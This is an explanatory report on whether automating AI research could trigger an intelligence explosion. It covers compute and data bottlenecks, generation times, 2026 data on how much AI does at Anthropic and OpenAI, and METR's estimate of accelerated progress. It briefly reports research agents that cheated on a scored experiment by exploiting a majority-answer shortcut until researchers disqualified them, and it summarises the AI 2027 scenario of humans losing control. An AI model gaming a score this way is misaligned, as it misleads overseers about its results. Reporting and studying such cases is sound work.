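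Nearly all of this assumes that extra AI researchers can keep working productively. Besides diminishing returns and a shortage of chips for experiments, Chan and colleagues list three other frictions: a shortage of data, tasks that AI can't do, and processes that inherently take time.

### Chips for experiments

An AI researcher has to test its ideas, and a chip running the researcher can't run a test at the same time. If careful thought can replace many experiments, a huge AI workforce can make up for the shortage of chips by choosing and designing its tests better. Otherwise, most of the workforce will be waiting for results.

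*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily compute can replace people's work. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so a company that could easily make that replacement should have bought much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the size of this response. If σ is 2, a 10% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute leads to about 20% more compute per employee.

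If σ is above 1, extra AI labour can make up for fixed compute, and an explosion requires only that *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, compute limits total research effort no matter how many AIs there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set one off without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

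They got opposite answers for the same companies, depending on how they measured compute. When they counted all research compute equally, σ was 2.58, so compute was no obstacle. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

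Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct data on research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption held the number of large experiments constant in the second version, which they warn could make the result badly wrong. The first version's result is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. With a different method, σ fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

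The underlying disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more of them. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. But they acknowledge that experiments the size of GPT-3 might reveal little once the best system is the size of a future "GPT-12". If useful experiments have to grow along with the best models, better algorithms don't let the same chips run more of them.

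Even if compute is a bottleneck, AI research might still accelerate greatly. In the earlier equation for programmers, with an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited AI could raise output by only 26%. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a much weaker bottleneck, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.83. With that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. A decade of progress would take four months, if ideas didn't get harder to find. Most people would probably call that an intelligence explosion, even though compute had limited the acceleration.

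### Data that nobody has written down

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. The alternative is learning from repeated attempts, which suits AI research because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. Other fields offer slower and less reliable feedback, so it matters how far skills learned in AI research carry over to them.

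In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues that a more data-efficient way to learn must exist, because people need far less data than AI does, and that automated researchers would probably find it quickly. An AI that learned this way could pick up law or drug discovery mostly from digital practice, and would need only a little data from people to check that the learning had worked.

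Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks that a shortage of data would slow the automation of AI research. Much of what a laboratory knows, such as which ideas are worth pursuing and how to coordinate dozens of projects, isn't written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he thinks, collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt to train on it would fail, and people would have to learn how to use this new kind of recording. He expects many such delays to stretch the takeoff by several years.

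Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, sees a similar limit. Some of the environments teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Skilled attackers have to design these, and McIntyre says there are only so many such people to hire. He told Transformer that a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

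Reed's objection applies more strongly to running a company or making chips than to improving a training algorithm, where an agent can check its work within hours. This suggests that AI could improve explosively in some fields and slowly in others. Ord points out that the model's *A* measures how efficiently an AI works, so a system could become enormously more efficient without becoming good at tasks that nobody knows how to score. Chan and colleagues also think AI could become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Such a system would be limited in scope even though an explosion produced it, a combination that neither camp usually considers.

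### How short a generation can get

A new model can't help with research until its training run has finished, and Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out this delay. At the tenfold pace, software quality would double about every two weeks. If each new generation still took three months to train, it would have to be about 100 times better than the last to maintain that pace.

Developers could shorten the wait by improving an existing model with further training or better tools, which takes much less time than training a new one from scratch. Eth and Davidson add that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could make the run a third as long and still have ten times as much effective compute for the new model. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before,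 any number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75% as long.

Ord's paper explains why this matters. The equation for *Ȧ* models progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement began to help with research the moment an AI found it. Real development happens in steps. Suppose software quality starts at 1 and rises by the square of its current value in each three-month generation. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after 15 months. The number stays finite after any number of generations, while the continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after three months.

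Growth without limit in a finite time therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero, fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, so that all of them fit into four years. If the generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows forever, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have passed. The size of each improvement matters little. Adding the same fixed amount each time is enough if the generations shrink fast enough, and no amount of improvement per generation can make up for generations that stay too long.

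Nobody in the debate seems to expect infinite ability, but Ord's result matters because it shows that generation time is the quantity to watch. He doubts that generation times can get anywhere near zero. Replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades, and better training methods take months to apply. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that alone changes too little to keep the process going.

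He therefore expects an explosive process, by default, to include a period of faster-than-exponential growth without a vertical asymptote. At first people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then eventually levels off as the technology approaches its limits. Going from human level to superintelligence overnight, the short end of Yudkowsky's range, would require either an enormous gain in a single generation or useful generations that last minutes.

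How reassuring this is depends on what counts as an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) uses the term only for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI that can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour or compute. Ord's argument makes an explosion in this sense less likely, but not self-sustaining acceleration, and progress could become dangerously fast without either. He notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the acceleration then stopped, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

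### More AI researchers or more capable ones

A few tasks that AI can't do could hold up all the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Davidson and three economists find that an explosion is possible in principle despite such tasks, if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

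*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this problem into a model of software research. The standard model treats a better AI as equivalent to more AIs. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it means that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks.

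An explosion needs both AI that can do a large share of research tasks and enough chips to run many copies of it. If AI can do half of all research tasks at almost no cost, people still have to do the other half, and with the elasticity Tadepalli uses, research can go at most about six times faster than with people alone. The limit rises to about 370 times when AI can do 90% of the tasks. But if AI can do nearly everything and a company with 1,000 researchers has only enough chips to run the equivalent of another 1,000, its research capacity can at most double, however capable each AI is.

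Tadepalli estimates a separate *r* for each kind of progress. For efficiency, he finds that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubles slightly more than once for each doubling of research effort, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a list of all the tasks in AI research and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the non-profit evaluator METR. If an AI has a time horizon of one hour, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. He combines this with the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people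 could do before. Part of the trend comes from extra compute, so he attributes only 46% of it to better software. This gives an *r* of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both figures were above 1, as an explosion requires, in 49% of the runs. Only the capability figure was above 1 in 37% of the runs, and only the efficiency figure in 7%. The efficiency figure was the lower of the two in 80% of the runs. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too poor to support a probability estimate.

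The finding that efficiency is usually the limit seems more robust than the 49%, but it also depends on a disputed number. Chan and colleagues assume that software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, a more than sixfold gain each year. If the compute needed to run AI fell that quickly, the efficiency figure would be about 2.1, well above the threshold. Tadepalli's model depends on the compute needed to run AI researchers, which need not fall at the same rate as the compute needed for training. Still, he finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

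The model leaves out compute for experiments and never reaches full automation. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as only a more efficient way to do an existing task. These omissions bias the result in different directions, so it is hard to say whether the model overstates or understates the chance of an explosion.

In the runs where only efficiency falls short, AI takes over a growing share of AI research, but progress doesn't become explosive. This outcome is the most favourable to limited AI, because capable research systems could remain in use for years without quickly producing far more capable ones. If both conditions hold, limited AI may still come first but have very little time to transform anything. The year and a half in Chan and colleagues' calculation is far shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economy to need.

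### What only the companies can measure

Most of the important inputs are known only inside AI companies. Outsiders don't know how much compute a company spends on experiments, on training and on running AI researchers, so Whitfill and Wu had to rely on a single ratio from a news report. Outsiders can follow the cost of running public models, but an explosion would begin with internal ones. They also don't know how long each round of improvement takes. Anthropic has sorted its model development work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings.

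Ho and Whitfill want experiments because historical data can't easily separate the effects of causes that grew at the same time. A company could give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later stage in which models learn from checked answers.

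Even complete data would leave much uncertain, because measurements apply only to the range they cover. Suppose AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability never reaches infinity, even though the first months look like the start of growth without limit. Ord concludes that an *r* above or below 1 today is only limited evidence of what will happen later.

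Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before the evidence is clear. Their first priority is for governments and outside auditors to know how far companies have automated research. Companies would report standard measures of this, because existing rules either don't properly cover AI used inside the company or don't specify what to report. Independent evaluators could also test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as bank supervisors do.

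The second priority is the ability to slow or steer the process. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, require certain automated research to run on isolated networks, and develop ways to pause particular work in a data centre. They could also negotiate international agreements and ways to verify them. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies promise not to let AI push software progress past a specific threshold, say five times its recent pace, without strong security and outside approval. Rules based only on chip counts would miss much of this, since a software-only explosion needs no new chips.

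Tadepalli would limit efficiency gains, since in his model an explosion can't happen without them, however capable AI becomes. At his central estimate, cutting the returns on efficiency research by about 6% would be enough to prevent one. If the true figure for those returns were 2.1, the cut would have to be more than half, so a regulator would need better data before choosing a limit.

The third priority is to help society adapt, with faster government decisions, medical defences against engineered diseases, and emergency plans for sudden job losses or a loss of control over AI. Chan and colleagues also want legal limits on how governments use AI, and they warn that the power to slow research could be abused. A badly designed rule might let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

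## 2026: How much of AI research AI now does

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does, with each company choosing what to measure and how. In October, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much of their research AI companies have automated, how much compute they give to experiments directed by AI, or how much AI's ideas contribute to better models. It also found that no system the companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

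### Most of the code, a quarter of the research

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and older automatic tools, rather than people, produced some of the rest. A securities filing in October reported that Claude's share for September was over 90%. The rise between May and September may be smaller than these figures suggest, because by June the company's leaders already estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

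Claude's share of the research is much lower. In September Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its AI research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that, between these extremes, AI "collaborates" if it does large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" if it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It either led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured.

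Here, Claude "leads" when somebody gives it a goal and it works out the method. This is a weaker sense of the word than usual, since a person who leads a research project normally decides what the project is for. The engineer's request about the crashing training jobs would probably qualify.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Work that goes through Claude leaves a detailed record, while a conversation in which two people decide to drop an experiment may leave none, so the ratings could overstate Claude's part. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level. But a task counts as led only once it crosses a threshold, and steady improvement on many similar tasks could push many of them past it at about the same time.

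The code figure is much higher than the research figure partly because writing code is only one stage of research. Epoch AI divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and most code belongs to the building stage. Counting lines also attributes code entirely to Claude even when people made many of the decisions behind it. Anthropic found that in a typical session with its programming agent, the user makes most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

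Claude's share of the code also rises because people ask for more code when it takes less effort to produce. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had kept writing as much code themselves as before, Claude would have written 87.5% of the total. A share that large therefore doesn't by itself show that Claude has taken over work people used to do, although one employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

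Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they don't amount to four years of research progress. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

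### Half the tasks, depending on the task

According to OpenAI's November report, its agents independently completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would have needed. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI used an AI classifier for much of the judging, according to its September report, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If failures are harder to confirm than successes, leaving those tasks out makes the agents look better than they are. OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. Those changes could bias the trend either way, since researchers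 may learn which tasks suit an agent but may also hand over harder ones as the agents improve.

The rates vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last two columns illustrate what the rates could mean for a researcher, assuming that a task takes a person 180 minutes and that the researcher has to start from scratch whenever the agent fails.

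| Kind of work | Agents succeed alone | Researcher's average time if briefing and checking take 15 minutes | If they take an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 53 minutes | 98 minutes |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 65 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 132 minutes | 177 minutes |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | 143 minutes | 188 minutes |
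| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% | 150 minutes | 195 minutes |

An agent that fails three times in four can still save time if its work is quick to check, but slow checking makes delegating a task take longer than doing it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Failed attempts are often partly usable, so the table somewhat understates how useful agents are.

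OpenAI's researchers evidently find it worthwhile to delegate work to AI. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each calendar day. Heavy use is weak evidence of progress, because OpenAI doesn't charge its researchers list prices and they may well run agents on tasks they would never have paid for.

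Staff surveys are a more direct attempt to measure the value, but their results disagree. In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much they produced with its newest model compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. OpenAI asked 101 employees what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their teammates or, in a separate question, 30% of their team's compute. If agents quadrupled everyone's output, a team could lose up to three quarters of its members and still produce at least as much as it would without agents. A limit of 40% implies that agents make each person only about 1.7 times as productive.

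The gap doesn't prove that either answer is wrong, because the surveys covered different companies, months and models, and people value colleagues for more than their output. But neither answer is precise. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat below fourfold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found similar problems, including sample size and framing, in an earlier Anthropic survey, and noted that people are poor at answering such questions.

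OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on the main training run credited people with all of them. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said that Codex had spotted key insights. Another had the main idea but couldn't get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few people's recollections, but little else has been published about whether people or AI come up with the ideas. They fit OpenAI's September finding that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

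### A problem with a score

Company averages are weak evidence of what an agent can do without human direction. Anthropic tested this in April 2026 by giving agents an open problem in AI safety (Wen, Qiu et al., *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem is how people can train AI if it becomes more capable than they are, since some of their judgments will be wrong. In the experiment, a small language model stood in for the people and a larger one for the more capable AI. The small model labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the agents had to get the larger model to learn what it would have learned from correct labels.

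The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the larger model to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting suggestion, such as reweighting the data. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. One of their methods, which scored 0.75, checks the small model's labels using the larger model's grouping of similar texts. A label that disagrees with the small model's labels for similar texts is probably wrong, so the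 method trains mostly on examples where the labels agree.

The agents did original research in a modest sense, and their result was far better than the human one, but they had advantages. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring without limit.

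Not all of the agents' methods worked in other settings. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming problems, both well above the human baseline. The second-best worked on mathematics but made programming results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they set up this last test badly, but also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

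Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the larger model to choose it, ignoring the small model. Anthropic's researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the research problem as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

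This kind of ability has also grown fast on another test with a fixed score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

By August, agents needed less help on well-defined safety problems too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained ten known faults, such as flattery and deception, out of models, one at a time. Research guidance from experienced people didn't improve the agents' results, whereas in April the agents had made much less progress when they weren't given vague starting suggestions. People still identified the faults and chose how to measure them.

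### A question without one

Much research has no score for an agent to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

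The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open agent framework. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for renting chips, and full access to a computer and the internet.

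The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was fine. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses even resembled the authors' own.

The agents failed at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and dropped them within hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the table model and, when those didn't work, concluded that no such signal would. One author called that conclusion "a huge leap".

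They also made poor use of criticism. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to rethink the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the result. That also weakens Anthropic's suggestion, after the April experiment, that many cheap attempts might make up for poor research judgment. More attempts can help only if the agent keeps trying different things and can tell which attempt was best.

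Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, are well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress. They acknowledge this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and say they recruited collaborators who didn't all share their views. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's framework, failed in nearly all the same ways. The two companies have since released stronger models, which might do better.

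The standard was also high, since few people could produce a good conference paper in six days on a question they had just received. But the agents had time left and feedback from their own reviewer that the papers were inadequate. A competent junior researcher in that position would probably have asked for advice or gone back to an earlier idea.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did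 better only about 20% of the time.

### Between a tool and a colleague

How much the missing judgment matters depends on what drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the work Claude does best. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up narrow, measurable work such as making models cheaper to run, but they don't expect this to lead to explosive self-improvement.

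Anthropic's view seems more accurate for the next few rounds of improvement. Agents can fix training failures and speed up code without coming up with original research questions, and those gains make the next round of experiments cheaper. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR has already estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection gets stronger the longer the process has to continue without a new idea, and people still supply most new ideas.

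When a task has a clear goal and a checkable result, the AI systems of late 2026 already do the work of research staff. They choose their own methods, work for hours or days, and sometimes outperform the people they work for. They are more than productivity tools because they can find methods their users hadn't thought of. Claude's contribution to Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was this kind of work, since a computer could check every step.

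AI systems can't yet take charge of an open question, notice that their approach is failing and find a better one. OpenAI's word "intern" fairly describes how much supervision they need, although unlike an intern, a system can run as thousands of copies at once. The systems are general in scope but limited in autonomy, and they have become a large part of the research workforce before any of them could do the research alone.

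## Late 2026: Whether progress has already sped up

Handing research to AI doesn't guarantee that AI will improve faster. Agents may do work that nobody needed, or new ideas may get harder to find as quickly as the agents get better at finding them. Outsiders could do little to check whether progress had sped up until METR, the non-profit evaluator behind the time-horizon measure, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026.

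### Two years of progress in one

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or an examiner can easily mark.

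According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

The main measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

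Three of those models are unreleased. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Adding the newest models raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had stepped up once, in the spring, and had not otherwise changed.

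Anthropic was using more compute, but METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it in late 2025, but METR doubts they explain why it lasted. The timing fits AI better, since scores began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress is now about 1.9 times the old rate, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on that guess AI alone would bring progress to about 1.7 times the old rate.

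Staff reported far larger gains in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain doesn't mean an equal gain for the whole company.

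The second reason matters more. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings and thinking included. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. Even if it were real, faster staff would still have to wait for experiments to run, so the models would improve much less than four times as fast. For the same reason, a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress is a much bigger change than a 1.7-fold increase in productivity.

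### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's conclusions depended on it. They do depend on it, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

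Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as commercially necessary. He also argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable if the speed-up is real, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the 80%, the figure that matters most for whether AI is improving itself.

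There are still some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment, and its own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic, which has full access to the data, has since reached a similar conclusion. The company had set a warning line at two years of progress in one year, and its August risk report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers. The published statement was therefore accurate, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the line. Anthropic later said in a stock-market filing that it had crossed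 the line, judging partly by what it expects from its next models.

### Other readings of the scores

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, tests and sets of models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, but almost all were close to 2. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals, in which case its earlier rate was unusually low, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests.

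Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord got 1.4 by a different route. Claude Mythos, one of the models in the series, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to bring a one-time gain. For example, suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If 5 of those points came from the larger run, the remaining 14 are 1.4 times the old rate. This explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's finding on compute unless Anthropic put an unusually large share of its chips into one model, which it may have done.

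Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it could show. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of software research separated efficiency from capability, checked the comparison between companies against public data. He had expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. But METR found signs that it sometimes understates how much models have improved in practice. In mathematics, for example, test scores rose hardly any faster in the year that AI began to solve some of the field's most famous problems.

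The choice between 1.4 and 2 depends largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. A figure close to 2 seems more likely for Anthropic, because both organizations agree on it. For the industry as a whole, 1.4 is better supported, and no outside evaluator has published a comparable study of another company.

### Whether Mythos was a jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. It came two months after its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but improved on it by more than eight months' worth of progress on the capabilities index, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The same analysis converts that gain into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, and 2.86 doublings would raise that to 87 hours, or more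 than two working weeks.

The 87-hour figure is a conversion rather than a direct measurement. Direct measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The simplest explanation for the gain is that Mythos is bigger. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times the size. Leaked information also placed it in a new tier of models above Opus. If size was the cause, later models may improve more slowly as spending on compute returns to its usual trend. Writing in May, Todd thought it less plausible that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress, though he couldn't rule it out.

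Epoch AI found in June that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. It was less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws.

AI Impacts counted a gain as a jump only if it equaled ten years of earlier progress. Neither gain comes close, since Mythos was ahead by only six or seven months. But people who defend computer systems had expected to have those months to prepare. Gaps between companies also closed quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index on 9 November, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

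Progress had also accelerated before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which rely on methods that people developed, so progress can speed up without a self-improvement loop.

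### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a company that builds AI mainly to do AI research. Early models write code and run experiments, which speeds up work on the next model. Later models take over deciding what to try, and people gradually lose the ability to follow the research. In the darker of its two endings, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027, people have lost any real chance of controlling their future, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone.

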